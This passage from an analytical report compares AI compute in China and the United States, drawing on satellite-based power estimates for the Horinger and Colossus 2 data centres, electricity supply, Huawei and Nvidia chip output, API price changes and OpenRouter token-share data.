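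Chip prices provide a better check. In a report on Huawei's chip plans, Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000 for the new Ascend 950DT, which does roughly half the work of an H100, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. That is about $40,000 per H100 equivalent for the Ascend and $16,000 for the B300. The ratio is again about 2.5, although the Ascend price is a guess.

### Estimating power from satellite images

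Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling in satellite images, counts the units and their fans, and measures their size. A statistical model, which the group fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then gives the capacity of each unit:

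IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At Google's site in Omaha, for example, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated their total capacity at 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow given in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

Some estimates are less accurate. Given the specifications, a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare, the model's results were 77% to 118% of it. But Epoch AI tuned the model on some of the same data, so the agreement is partly a result of that tuning. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of roughly 120 to 240 MW for Horinger.

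Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 GW for one Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, so the model does not work on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images, which makes the work harder for outsiders to repeat.

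In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied the method to three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The North zone had very little cooling equipment, so they concluded that it probably held no powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 MW. They checked each for signs that it was running, such as water vapour above a cooling tower or coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when a blade moves while the satellite is recording the image. Three of the four showed such signs. The racks in the wider Horinger area are reportedly about 76% full, so Epoch AI reduced the capacity of those three buildings to match, which gave 170 MW.

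Cottier and Bye inferred which chips each building held from what Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Their 90% confidence interval for the total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents.

Estimates of a data centre's compute depend heavily on which chips it is assumed to hold. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its compute estimate for Huawei's data centre in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had assumed too many 910Cs, an error that better images would not have prevented. The new estimate replaces most of them with a mixture that includes 84,000 Nvidia H20s, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules.

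### Horinger and Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye's main finding is that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger has 18% as much IT power, so comparing only megawatts would make the gap look less than half as wide.

The estimate for Colossus 2 is much more certain than the one for Horinger. SpaceX disclosed the number of processors at Colossus 2 in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI checked the filing against the site's cooling equipment, which could support about 850 MW of IT power, and its turbines, which could supply about 900 MW. Nobody outside Huawei has a comparable count for Horinger. But even the top of Horinger's confidence interval, 141,000 H100e, is less than 13% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, so the American site is far larger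 despite the uncertainty.

Colossus 2 has also kept growing. By late November, Epoch AI put it at 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e, which would lower Horinger's share to 5.5%. Epoch AI expects Building 2 at Horinger to open in late December, which should raise the Chinese total to about 104,000 H100e and change the percentage again.

A comparison of two sites can't establish the ratio between two countries, because China could have many medium-sized data centres where the United States has a few very large ones. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two sites, in Ulanqab and Wuhu, likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but Epoch AI estimates that its data cover only 46% of the world's AI compute. The finding bears most directly on how much compute China can concentrate in one place, which matters for very large training runs.

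### When more megawatts do not mean more chips

Grid connection requests can count the same project several times. Suppose a developer needs one 500 MW site and expects long delays. It can apply to three utilities and build wherever it gets a connection first. The three utilities then report 1,500 MW of future demand for a data centre that will use 500 MW. Other applicants have no customer and hope to sell a site with a power connection to someone who does. A larger deposit would discourage both duplicate and speculative requests, so requests backed by one are better evidence of future demand. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that project pipelines are surging, while bottlenecks make the more aggressive near-term scenarios for electricity demand less likely. A growing queue may therefore partly reflect a shortage of connections, as developers apply earlier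 and in more places.

Even a working power connection may serve something other than AI. The North zone at Horinger has the same type of buildings as the zones with AI chips on the same campus, but probably does more ordinary computing. Cheap electricity also attracts projects before anyone knows what will fill them. Ulanqab had attracted 84 data centre projects by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *How a windswept city in north China became an AI powerhouse* (2026), and Alibaba's cloud business cited abundant, cheap green power as a main reason for choosing the city. Planned capacity there far exceeds working capacity. VNET's campus in the city had 221 MW in operation in 2026, as part of a programme for 10 GW by 2036.

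A company can finish a building before it has the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* cited a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the Chinese developer Z.ai had completed a 1 GW site and switched on part of it. If 1 GW is the site's total power supply, about 714 MW is available for IT equipment. At Horinger's 2.1 kW per H100e, the site could hold 340,000 H100e, four times as many as Horinger. Huawei is the likely supplier, and 340,000 H100e would be nearly two fifths of the computing power Epoch AI expects it to produce in 2026. The estimate is therefore an upper limit until there is evidence that the chips have been delivered.

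Working data centres typically use an average of 60% to 80% of their power capacity, according to Epoch AI. An analyst who starts from an electricity bill therefore has to divide the average power use by that share to find the capacity.

### Does abundant electricity put China ahead?

Tian and Wen report that China generated 10,600 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. China plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the European Union's total capacity. American developers are waiting for transmission lines and transformers, and the United States imports some of its transformers. OpenAI warned that the United States cannot keep its lead in AI if this "electron gap" persists, though it was also urging Washington to speed up power plant construction.

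Data centres are still a small part of either country's electricity demand. The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide used roughly 480 TWh in 2025, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expects them to use about 950 TWh by 2030. China's total electricity consumption grew by about 520 TWh in 2025, more than all the world's data centres used that year.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
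| Electricity generated in 2025 | About 4,400 TWh | 10,600 TWh |
| Growth in demand, 2025 | About 2% | 5.2% |
| Expected growth in demand, 2026 | Close to 2% | 5.5% |
| Sources of growth that the IEA names for 2026 | Data centres, air conditioning, industry | Manufacturing, electric vehicle charging |

The 2026 forecasts come from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). Data centres accounted for around half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Their half was roughly 45 TWh, equivalent to an extra 5 GW running all year. US growth is therefore some evidence of a data centre boom, but Chinese growth is much weaker evidence because factories and cars would have raised demand whether or not China had many AI chips.

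The strongest argument that China has an advantage is that its plentiful power makes up for its inefficient chips. SemiAnalysis describes a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend 910Cs, about five times as many chips as Nvidia's rival system. Each Huawei chip has only a third of the performance of its Nvidia counterpart, but the full system has nearly twice the computing power. It also uses more electricity, which is less of a constraint in a country with power to spare.

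It still needs the chips, however. The compute a country can actually use is limited by whichever runs out first:

usable H100e = the smaller of (H100e installed) and (IT power ÷ IT power per H100e)

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s (H100e), and that Nvidia will ship 23 million H100e. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of the estimates. The main bottleneck for Huawei is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei's AI chips were in short supply even in China.

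At Horinger's efficiency, Huawei's entire output for 2026 would need about 1.8 GW of IT power, or 2.6 GW with overheads. China plans to add an average of 300 GW of generating capacity a year. Much of it will be wind and solar, which produce well below their rated maximum, but even at a fifth of that maximum, a year's new plants would supply 60 GW, and Huawei's chips would use less than 5% of that. Under these conditions, more power stations would not give China more AI compute. Nvidia's output would need roughly 25 GW at the efficiency of Colossus 2, and somewhat less with newer chips, which is why American companies worry much more about electricity.

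China's electricity figures also exclude the computing power that its companies rent abroad. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade outlet, relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100e in 2026, more than Huawei's output for the year.

Abundant electricity would matter much more if chips stopped being scarce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI chip deficit* argues that China could build some of the world's largest AI data centres if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to it in a year. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so at the efficiency of Colossus 1 those chips would need around 5 GW including overheads. China could probably supply that much power quickly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* sees a serious chance of China overtaking the United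 States after 2030 if it masters the most advanced chipmaking machines just as American data centres run short of power.

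## API prices: cost, scarcity and competition

API prices are public, so an analyst can track them daily without waiting for quarterly accounts. A low price may mean that a company runs its models efficiently, but it could also be selling at a loss, have spare chips or offer a weaker model.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) collected list prices in September 2026. The table gives some of them, in dollars per million tokens. Cached input is text that the model has recently processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. The company stores the intermediate results so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

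| Model | Developer | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek (China) | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| V4.1 Flash, peak | DeepSeek (China) | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI (US) | Not given | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | $0.30 | $3 | $15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI (US) | $0.40 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic (US) | $0.50 | $5 | $25 |

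DeepSeek, which publishes its models' parameters, charged far less for V4.1 Flash than OpenAI and Anthropic charged for their larger models. The developers' nationality does not explain the price differences. Moonshot AI, which is Chinese like DeepSeek, charged three quarters of the price of Sol, while OpenAI's small model, Luna, cost as much per output token as V4.1 Flash did at peak hours.

### What a price contains

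An API price has three parts, all per million tokens:

price = running cost + scarcity premium + margin

The running cost per million tokens is the hourly cost of a chip, including electricity and the building, divided by the millions of tokens it processes in that hour. The scarcity premium is the extra amount buyers pay when there are too few chips to serve everyone at the usual price. The margin is whatever remains of the price, and it has to cover research and training. It is negative if the company sells below cost to win customers.

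Quality affects two of these parts. A larger model usually needs more computation per token, which raises the running cost, and a better model lets the seller charge a higher margin.

Suppose an analyst sees a price of $1. Three very different companies could be charging it:

| | Efficient company | Company selling at a loss | Company short of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $0.40 | $1.40 | $0.60 |
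| Scarcity premium | $0 | $0 | $0.30 |
| Margin | $0.60 | −$0.40 | $0.10 |
| Price | $1 | $1 | $1 |

An analyst can't separate cost, scarcity and margin from a single price. A second price helps only if some of these parts are the same in both. DeepSeek's prices come close to meeting this condition. *Models & Pricing* lists a million output tokens from its larger model, V4-Pro, at $3.96 during peak hours and $1.98 at other times. The model is the same, and a chip costs its owner about as much at noon as at midnight. If DeepSeek also wants the same margin all day, the $1.98 difference is a scarcity premium. The peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays in Beijing, so the shortage seems to follow the Chinese working day. This reading is plausible but not certain, because a company with loyal daytime customers might charge them more even without a shortage.

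### What DeepSeek has disclosed about its costs

In 2025 DeepSeek published an unusually detailed estimate of its running costs. It assumed that an Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, rents for $2 an hour. According to Capital Brief, DeepSeek calculated that serving its V3 and R1 models for a day cost $87,072 at that price, which implies about 1,800 chips running around the clock. Its theoretical revenue for the same day was $562,027, so the profit would have been 545% of cost, or about 85% of revenue.

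DeepSeek said its actual revenue was "substantially lower", because its website and app were free and it gave discounts at off-peak hours. The estimate also left out research and training. If the assumed rent were $4 an hour instead of $2, the profit would fall from 545% of cost to 223%. But DeepSeek needed to collect only about 16% of the theoretical revenue to cover the $2 rent. If its token counts were right, this is fairly good evidence that its list prices in 2025 were above running cost, though poor evidence about whether the company as a whole made money.

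A second disclosure, in December 2026, compared two kinds of chip. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) reports that one Huawei Ascend 950DT running V4.1 Flash at 80% load brought in 117.9 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. A rival chip, which 赵 thinks is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, brought in 318.1 yuan.

These figures are revenue, so they don't give a margin. But if DeepSeek valued both chips' output at the same prices, their ratio shows how much work each chip does. The Huawei chip did 37% as much as its rival, so it would have to cost less than 37% as much per hour to produce tokens more cheaply. Epoch AI guesses that Huawei's 950DT costs half as much as Nvidia's B300. If the rival chip costs about as much as a B300, the chip cost per token is about a third higher on Huawei's hardware. The comparison may not hold for other kinds of work. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for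 Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes the data as a two-hour snapshot in which requests averaged 98,000 input tokens, most of them cached.

### How fast prices fall at a fixed quality

A change in the average price of models between two years reflects both cheaper computing and better models. Researchers hold quality constant by estimating a quality-adjusted price, the lowest price for a fixed level of performance. They pick a test and a score, find the price of the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date, and measure how fast that price falls.

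In March 2025, Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher at $0.12 per million tokens. Those two prices alone imply a 27-fold fall per year. Epoch AI fitted a line through all six record-low prices between those dates and estimated a 40-fold fall per year.

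The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and score. The highest rate rests on very little data, apparently four models that reached GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond over seven months, as the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12. That is a factor of about 60, and it becomes 900 only if the same pace continues for a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not persist.

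Other sources also repeat these results without new measurements. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index for a 280-fold fall in price between November 2022 and October 2024. The start and end prices, $20 and $0.07, are the same as in Epoch AI's table, so an analyst should not count the two as independent evidence.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price of a token. They recovered old prices from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, for April 2024 to October 2025. They then multiplied those prices by the number of tokens each model had used on the test. For GPQA Diamond they had 138 prices for 93 models. Their regression was:

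ln(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × time

The middle term adjusts for quality, so c measures how fast costs change for models with the same score. If c is −2 per year, the cost falls by a factor of e², or about 7.4, each year. The analysis excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a careful buyer would not choose it.

Estimated costs fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. On GPQA Diamond, the factor was 31 for the highest band of scores and 1.7 for the lowest. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, used only 21 prices, and its margin of error was wide enough to include no progress.

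To find out how much of the fall came from better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can sell in competition with one another. They assumed that this competition keeps margins small, and divided the fall in price by the fall in the price of hardware. For example, if open-weight prices fell to a quarter in a year while the same computation became 25% cheaper on new chips, algorithms would account for the remaining factor of 3. Their actual estimate for algorithms was also a factor of about 3 a year. It includes gains from smaller models that match the scores of larger ones and from better software for running them. It would also include any change in the sellers' margins, because it is what remains after the division.

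*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found much slower declines. Du divided 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers and estimated that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. For flagship models, the fitted curve explained only 3% of the variation, so there was no useful trend.

| Study | Period | What stays fixed | Unit | Yearly fall in price |
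|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2021 to early 2025 | Benchmark score | Token | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to October 2025 | Benchmark score | Whole benchmark run | 5 to 10 times |
| Du | 2020 to 2026 | Price tier | Input token | 1.9 times (economy), 1.6 times (mid-range) |

The first two studies differ partly because newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each token may be cheap, but these models use many more of them, and only a benchmark-level measure accounts for that. Gundlach and colleagues also had many more models for each benchmark, and their data begin after the steep early price falls of 2023. Both studies found the fastest declines at high levels of performance.

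Du's estimates are lower mainly because they do not hold quality constant. A mid-range model in 2026 is far better than one in 2023, and the half-life does not reflect that improvement. The tiers are also defined partly by price, with boundaries at $0.50 and $5 per million input tokens. A model that becomes much cheaper can therefore drop into a lower tier, which hides some of the price decline. Du does not apply the boundaries consistently, since the mid-range example begins with GPT-4 at $30.

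Du's paper is more useful on competition. It finds a break in the trend in May 2024, when DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 and OpenAI released the much cheaper GPT-4o. Du also argues that high prices for reasoning models came from market power, citing DeepSeek's price of $0.55 for R1 when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. DeepSeek's 2025 disclosure supports the assumption that R1's price covered its running cost, but it does not show that o1 cost as little to run, so part of the price gap may have reflected a difference in cost.

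OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) put Luna's cost per task at about 6% of what comparable models had cost a year earlier. That is a fall by a factor of about 17, faster than the average that Gundlach and colleagues found but slower than their top band. The figure covers one model that OpenAI chose to promote, just after a large price cut.

### What independent hosts reveal about open-weight models

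If a company keeps its model's parameters secret, only it and any partners it licenses can set prices for access. With an open-weight model, independent hosts compete to sell access. They did not pay for the training and offer nearly the same product, so competition should push their prices down towards the cost of running the model.

Eleven companies sold access to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6 (Reasoning) API 服务商基准测试与分析*. The five cheapest charged between $0.58 and $0.61 per million tokens for a mix of input and output. This narrow range suggests that these five had little margin left to cut.

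CoreWeave, an American cloud company, charged the lowest price of the five. Its price reflects what it pays for chips and power, not what Moonshot pays in China. A low hosting price is good evidence that Moonshot engineered a model that needs little computation, but almost no evidence of whether chips are plentiful or cheap in China.

A developer's own price is more informative when compared with the prices other hosts charge for the same model. A developer that charges less than the cheapest host has lower costs, receives public support or is selling at a loss. One that charges more may be earning a margin or rationing scarce chips. In an earlier analysis on LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that developers of open-weight models often charged significantly more than other hosts, perhaps because buyers trusted them to run their own models properly.

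Hosting prices are an imperfect measure of cost. Some hosts compress the model's parameters, which saves money but may make the answers worse. Two of the five cheapest K2.6 services were labeled as using compressed formats. A commenter on the LessWrong analysis objected that hosts also trade price against speed. The researchers agreed that many do, but hoped that always using the cheapest host would at least make the comparison consistent.

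Hosts may also copy the developer's price. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists immediate access to V4-Pro at $1.32 for input and $3.96 for output, exactly DeepSeek's peak prices. Doubleword's price for work that can wait is the same as DeepSeek's off-peak price. Two companies with different hardware are unlikely to have identical costs, so an analyst can learn very little from this match about what it costs to run V4-Pro.

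### Price changes in 2026

A price change can have several causes, and an analyst can separate them only by looking for other things that each cause should produce.

| Explanation | What else an analyst should see |
|---|---|
| More efficient software or models | More tokens per chip-hour; the new price lasts; for an open-weight model, hosts lower their prices too |
| New or cheaper chips | The price changes soon after the chips arrive, for most models that run on them |
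| Shortage or surplus of chips | In a shortage, higher prices at busy hours, limits on use and rising chip rents; in a surplus, the reverse |
| Competition for market share | Rivals cut prices within weeks; some cuts are temporary; margins fall |

OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens, and credited greater efficiency. The company said its larger model, Sol, had helped cut serving costs by 20% and raise the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. Even if both gains applied fully to Luna and did not overlap, they would reduce its serving cost by only about 30%. OpenAI also cited better request routing and other improvements but did not say how much they saved.

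The timing also suggests competition played a part. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that the cut came only three weeks after the model's launch, and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI. A fivefold efficiency gain in three weeks is hard to believe, so the launch price probably included a large margin or ignored savings that OpenAI already expected. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* argues that lower costs lead to wider use, then to revenue and further investment, which gives the company a reason to cut prices even if its margin shrinks.

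Other American companies also changed their pricing plans at about the same time. According to PYMNTS, Google halved the price of Gemini 3.6 Flash within weeks of its launch, but only until the end of the year. Anthropic cancelled an announced price rise from $2 to $3 for Claude Sonnet 5. Three companies are unlikely to have made separate technical breakthroughs in the same six weeks. Figures for Luna's tokens per chip-hour before and after OpenAI's price cut would settle how much of the cut came from efficiency, and OpenAI's margin on API sales would also help. The cut suggests that OpenAI had enough chips to serve more users of its small model, since a company that is turning customers away has little reason to attract new ones.

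DeepSeek's V4-Pro went through a cut and a rise within four months. The table shows what DeepSeek charged for a million output tokens.

| Date in 2026 | V4-Pro output price |
|---|---|
| April, at launch | $3.48 |
| May, after the permanent cut | $0.87 |
| From 16 August, peak hours | $3.96 |
| From 16 August, other hours | $1.98 |

Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro* (2026) reported that DeepSeek did not say whether new Huawei chips were the reason for the cut in May. Fortune (2026) had reported at the launch that DeepSeek expected to lower the price as Huawei made more Ascend 950 chips, but DeepSeek expected large numbers of them only in the second half of the year. The new price had begun as a temporary promotion, and Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) linked its extension to competition and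 a coming round of fundraising. Showing rapid growth in use helps a company that is about to seek investors.

In June, *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, cited DeepSeek's cut among a series of cuts in computing prices. It quoted experts who called them a lasting fall in costs, not a short-term promotion. Two months later, DeepSeek more than quadrupled V4-Pro's peak price. Running costs could still have fallen in May, but lower costs alone can't explain a price that went back up so quickly.

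Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) correctly reports the largest August increase, which appears to be for cached input at peak hours, from about $0.0035 to $0.044. Output prices rose less, by 355% at peak hours and 128% at other times.

DeepSeek said it was adjusting prices "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). This explanation is consistent with a shortage, as is the higher price at busy hours. DeepSeek also limited each V4-Pro customer to 500 simultaneous requests, compared with 2,500 for its smaller model. But Rai adds that the company was raising money and preparing to go public, which would give it a reason to show investors a better margin.

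If the shortage explanation is right, the gap between peak and off-peak prices should shrink as Huawei delivers more chips. This would be hard to check with V4-Pro's prices, because they no longer describe a separate product. In September DeepSeek began sending V4-Pro requests to the newer V4.1 Flash (TechNode, *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash*, 2026).

Open weights limited DeepSeek's price rise less than one analyst had forecast. Before the rise, Asia Business Daily's *Are AI Stocks Really Overpriced?* quoted an analyst at KB Securities, a Korean brokerage, who expected DeepSeek to no more than double its prices because other hosts could undercut it. Even the off-peak output price more than doubled. The other hosts may also have faced a shortage, or may have preferred to raise their prices along with DeepSeek's.

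Other Chinese companies also raised their API prices in 2026. By August, Tencent's cloud business had done so twice and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) three times, according to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*. Yicai Global attributed the pressure on prices to demand for computing outpacing supply. Prices were therefore rising in China in the same summer that American companies were cutting theirs. This is reasonable evidence that chips were scarcer in China, and it agrees with the estimates of Huawei's limited output. The evidence is weaker because Chinese prices started so low that the increases may only have restored normal margins.

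The reported 58% price rise for Kimi K2.6 is the difference between its price for new input and that of an older model, K2.5. *Kimi K2.6 Pricing* (Super Jarvis, 2026) compares Moonshot's price lists for the two models. New input cost $0.60 per million tokens for K2.5 and $0.95 for K2.6, while output rose by a third, from $3 to $4. A customer who sends three new input tokens for every output token pays 43% more per token for K2.6. Moonshot may have charged more because K2.6 was better, because it cost more to run, or because chips were short. Independent hosts' prices for both models would help distinguish these explanations. If hosts charge about the same for each, the running cost has barely changed and Moonshot is charging for quality or scarcity.

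### The cost of a finished task

Buyers care more about the cost of getting a job done than about the price of a token. Under simple assumptions, namely that the buyer can spot a failure at no cost and each new attempt is equally likely to succeed, the average cost is:

cost per finished task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ success rate

A model with a lower price per token can cost more per finished task. Suppose model A costs $1 per million tokens, uses 600,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time, while model B costs $4 per million, uses 100,000 tokens and succeeds 80% of the time. A finished task then costs an average of $1.20 with A and $0.50 with B. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar effect across the industry. The cost of running their benchmarks stayed flat or rose even as the price of a given score fell, because developers kept releasing larger models that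 reasoned at greater length.

Advertised price gaps often don't account for how many tokens each model uses. ByteDance charges 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens for Doubao 2.1 Pro, and says that using it costs almost 80% less than using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). A customer would save that much only if Doubao needed about as many tokens and attempts as Anthropic's models to do the same work.

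The price gap between models also depends on the type of token. This matters particularly for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps and reread the same material at each one. Franzen considers an agent that rereads 500,000 cached tokens 100 times. The rereading alone would cost $0.15 with V4.1 Flash at off-peak hours, $20 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 with Claude Opus 5. Sol is 133 times as expensive as V4.1 Flash for rereading cached tokens but only 33 times as expensive for output.

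The gap between two models can also be wider in cost per task than in token prices. OpenAI, which chose both the test and the rival model, estimates that Luna does better than Anthropic's Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at a cost per task nearly 99% lower. Luna's price per output token is about 98% lower than Fable 5's, so Luna probably used fewer tokens too.

An outside comparison also favoured DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Digital Pakistan reported in May that Artificial Analysis needed $268 to run its set of benchmarks on V4-Pro, about 12 times as much on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 19 times as much on Claude Opus 4.7. These costs per run reflect how many tokens each model used but not how many answers it got right. They soon went out of date. If the $268 reflected the May price and output made up most of the bill, the same run would have cost about $1,200 at peak hours after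 the August increase. If GPT-5.5's price had not changed, its run would then have cost less than three times as much as V4-Pro's, although neither model had changed.

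## Routing platforms: whose models developers choose

Routing platforms, which pass developers' requests on to AI models, show some of the choices developers make among models at their listed prices. The best known is OpenRouter, an American company that publishes how many tokens each model processes for these requests. Chinese models have led American ones in its weekly rankings since late April 2026, and news reports often describe this as a lead in worldwide use.

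### How OpenRouter works and what it counts

OpenRouter lets developers use models from several AI companies through one account, instead of a separate account with each, and switch models by changing a name in the request. It forwards the request to a company that runs the model, returns the answer and takes a fee of about 5% (Asplund, 2026, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*). By April 2026, the platform had more than five million developers and over 400 models (Yang, 2026, *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*).

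OpenRouter counts a model's input and output tokens together. It ranks free and paid versions of a model separately and leaves out requests that customers keep private. Its main chart lists the nine most-used models and groups the rest as "Others". Another chart shows each developer's share of requests, regardless of their length. OpenRouter warns that neither chart measures users or spending.

The token counts come from the companies that run the models, and models divide text into tokens differently. A page that is 1,000 tokens for one model may be 1,200 for another, so the OpenRouter documentation warns against comparing counts from different companies directly. Such differences could change close rankings but can't explain a fourfold lead.

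### The study of 100 trillion tokens

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest analysis of these data. Three of its five authors work at OpenRouter and two at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. Both companies benefit if developers use many models through a shared platform instead of buying from one supplier, and this is the conclusion reached in the study. That interest is a reason to treat the study's interpretations with more caution than its token counts.

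The study used records of billions of requests, mainly from November 2024 to November 2025. The records included the model, the company running it and the number of tokens, but not the text. To find out what people used models for, OpenRouter ran a classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and answers, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The study based each customer's location on billing details and each model's nationality on where its developer was based, counting Taiwan and Hong Kong as Chinese.

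Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. They averaged 13% over the year, about the same as open-weight models from elsewhere. Closed models from outside China averaged 70%. Programming's share of all tokens grew from about 11% in early 2025 to more than half by November.

Asian customers' share of spending rose from 13% to 31%. But English made up 83% of tokens and simplified Chinese only 5%, so the growth of Chinese models probably did not come mainly from users in China. Language is an imperfect guide to where users are, since Chinese programmers may write their prompts in English.

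Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover only one platform and exclude large companies' other purchases, locally run models and internal systems. They also note that a billing address may not show where a customer works. They still call OpenRouter a "representative lens" on worldwide use because it is large and diverse, but a large sample can be unrepresentative if certain kinds of customer are more likely to use the platform.

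### Three measures of the Chinese share

Reports on Chinese models' share mix up three measures: their share of all tokens on OpenRouter, their share among the nine models named in its chart, and their share of the tokens used by American companies. The reported figures for February 2026 differ widely. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) gave 61% of all tokens. CNBC found that American companies had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models in every week since 8 February. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) cited CNBC for a share of 6% to 13%.

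The 61% figure was probably a share among the top-ranked models. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* gives totals for the Chinese and American models in the top nine, which put the Chinese share of that group at 59% in mid-March. The 6% to 13% range does not fit any of the three measures for that month.

Later reports give enough data to calculate two of the measures. The table's late March figures come from Li's *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week* (2026), and those for the following week come from CCPIT's *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026). The September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), the October figures from Chu, and the November figures from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Tokens are in trillions.

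| Week in 2026 | All tokens | Chinese models in top nine | US models in top nine | Chinese share of top nine | Chinese share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23–29 March | 22.7 | 9.9 | 3.0 | 77% | At least 43% |
| 30 March–5 April | 27 | 13.0 | 3.0 | 81% | At least 48% |
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 74% | At least 48% |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 82% | At least 50% |
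| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 85% | At least 53% |

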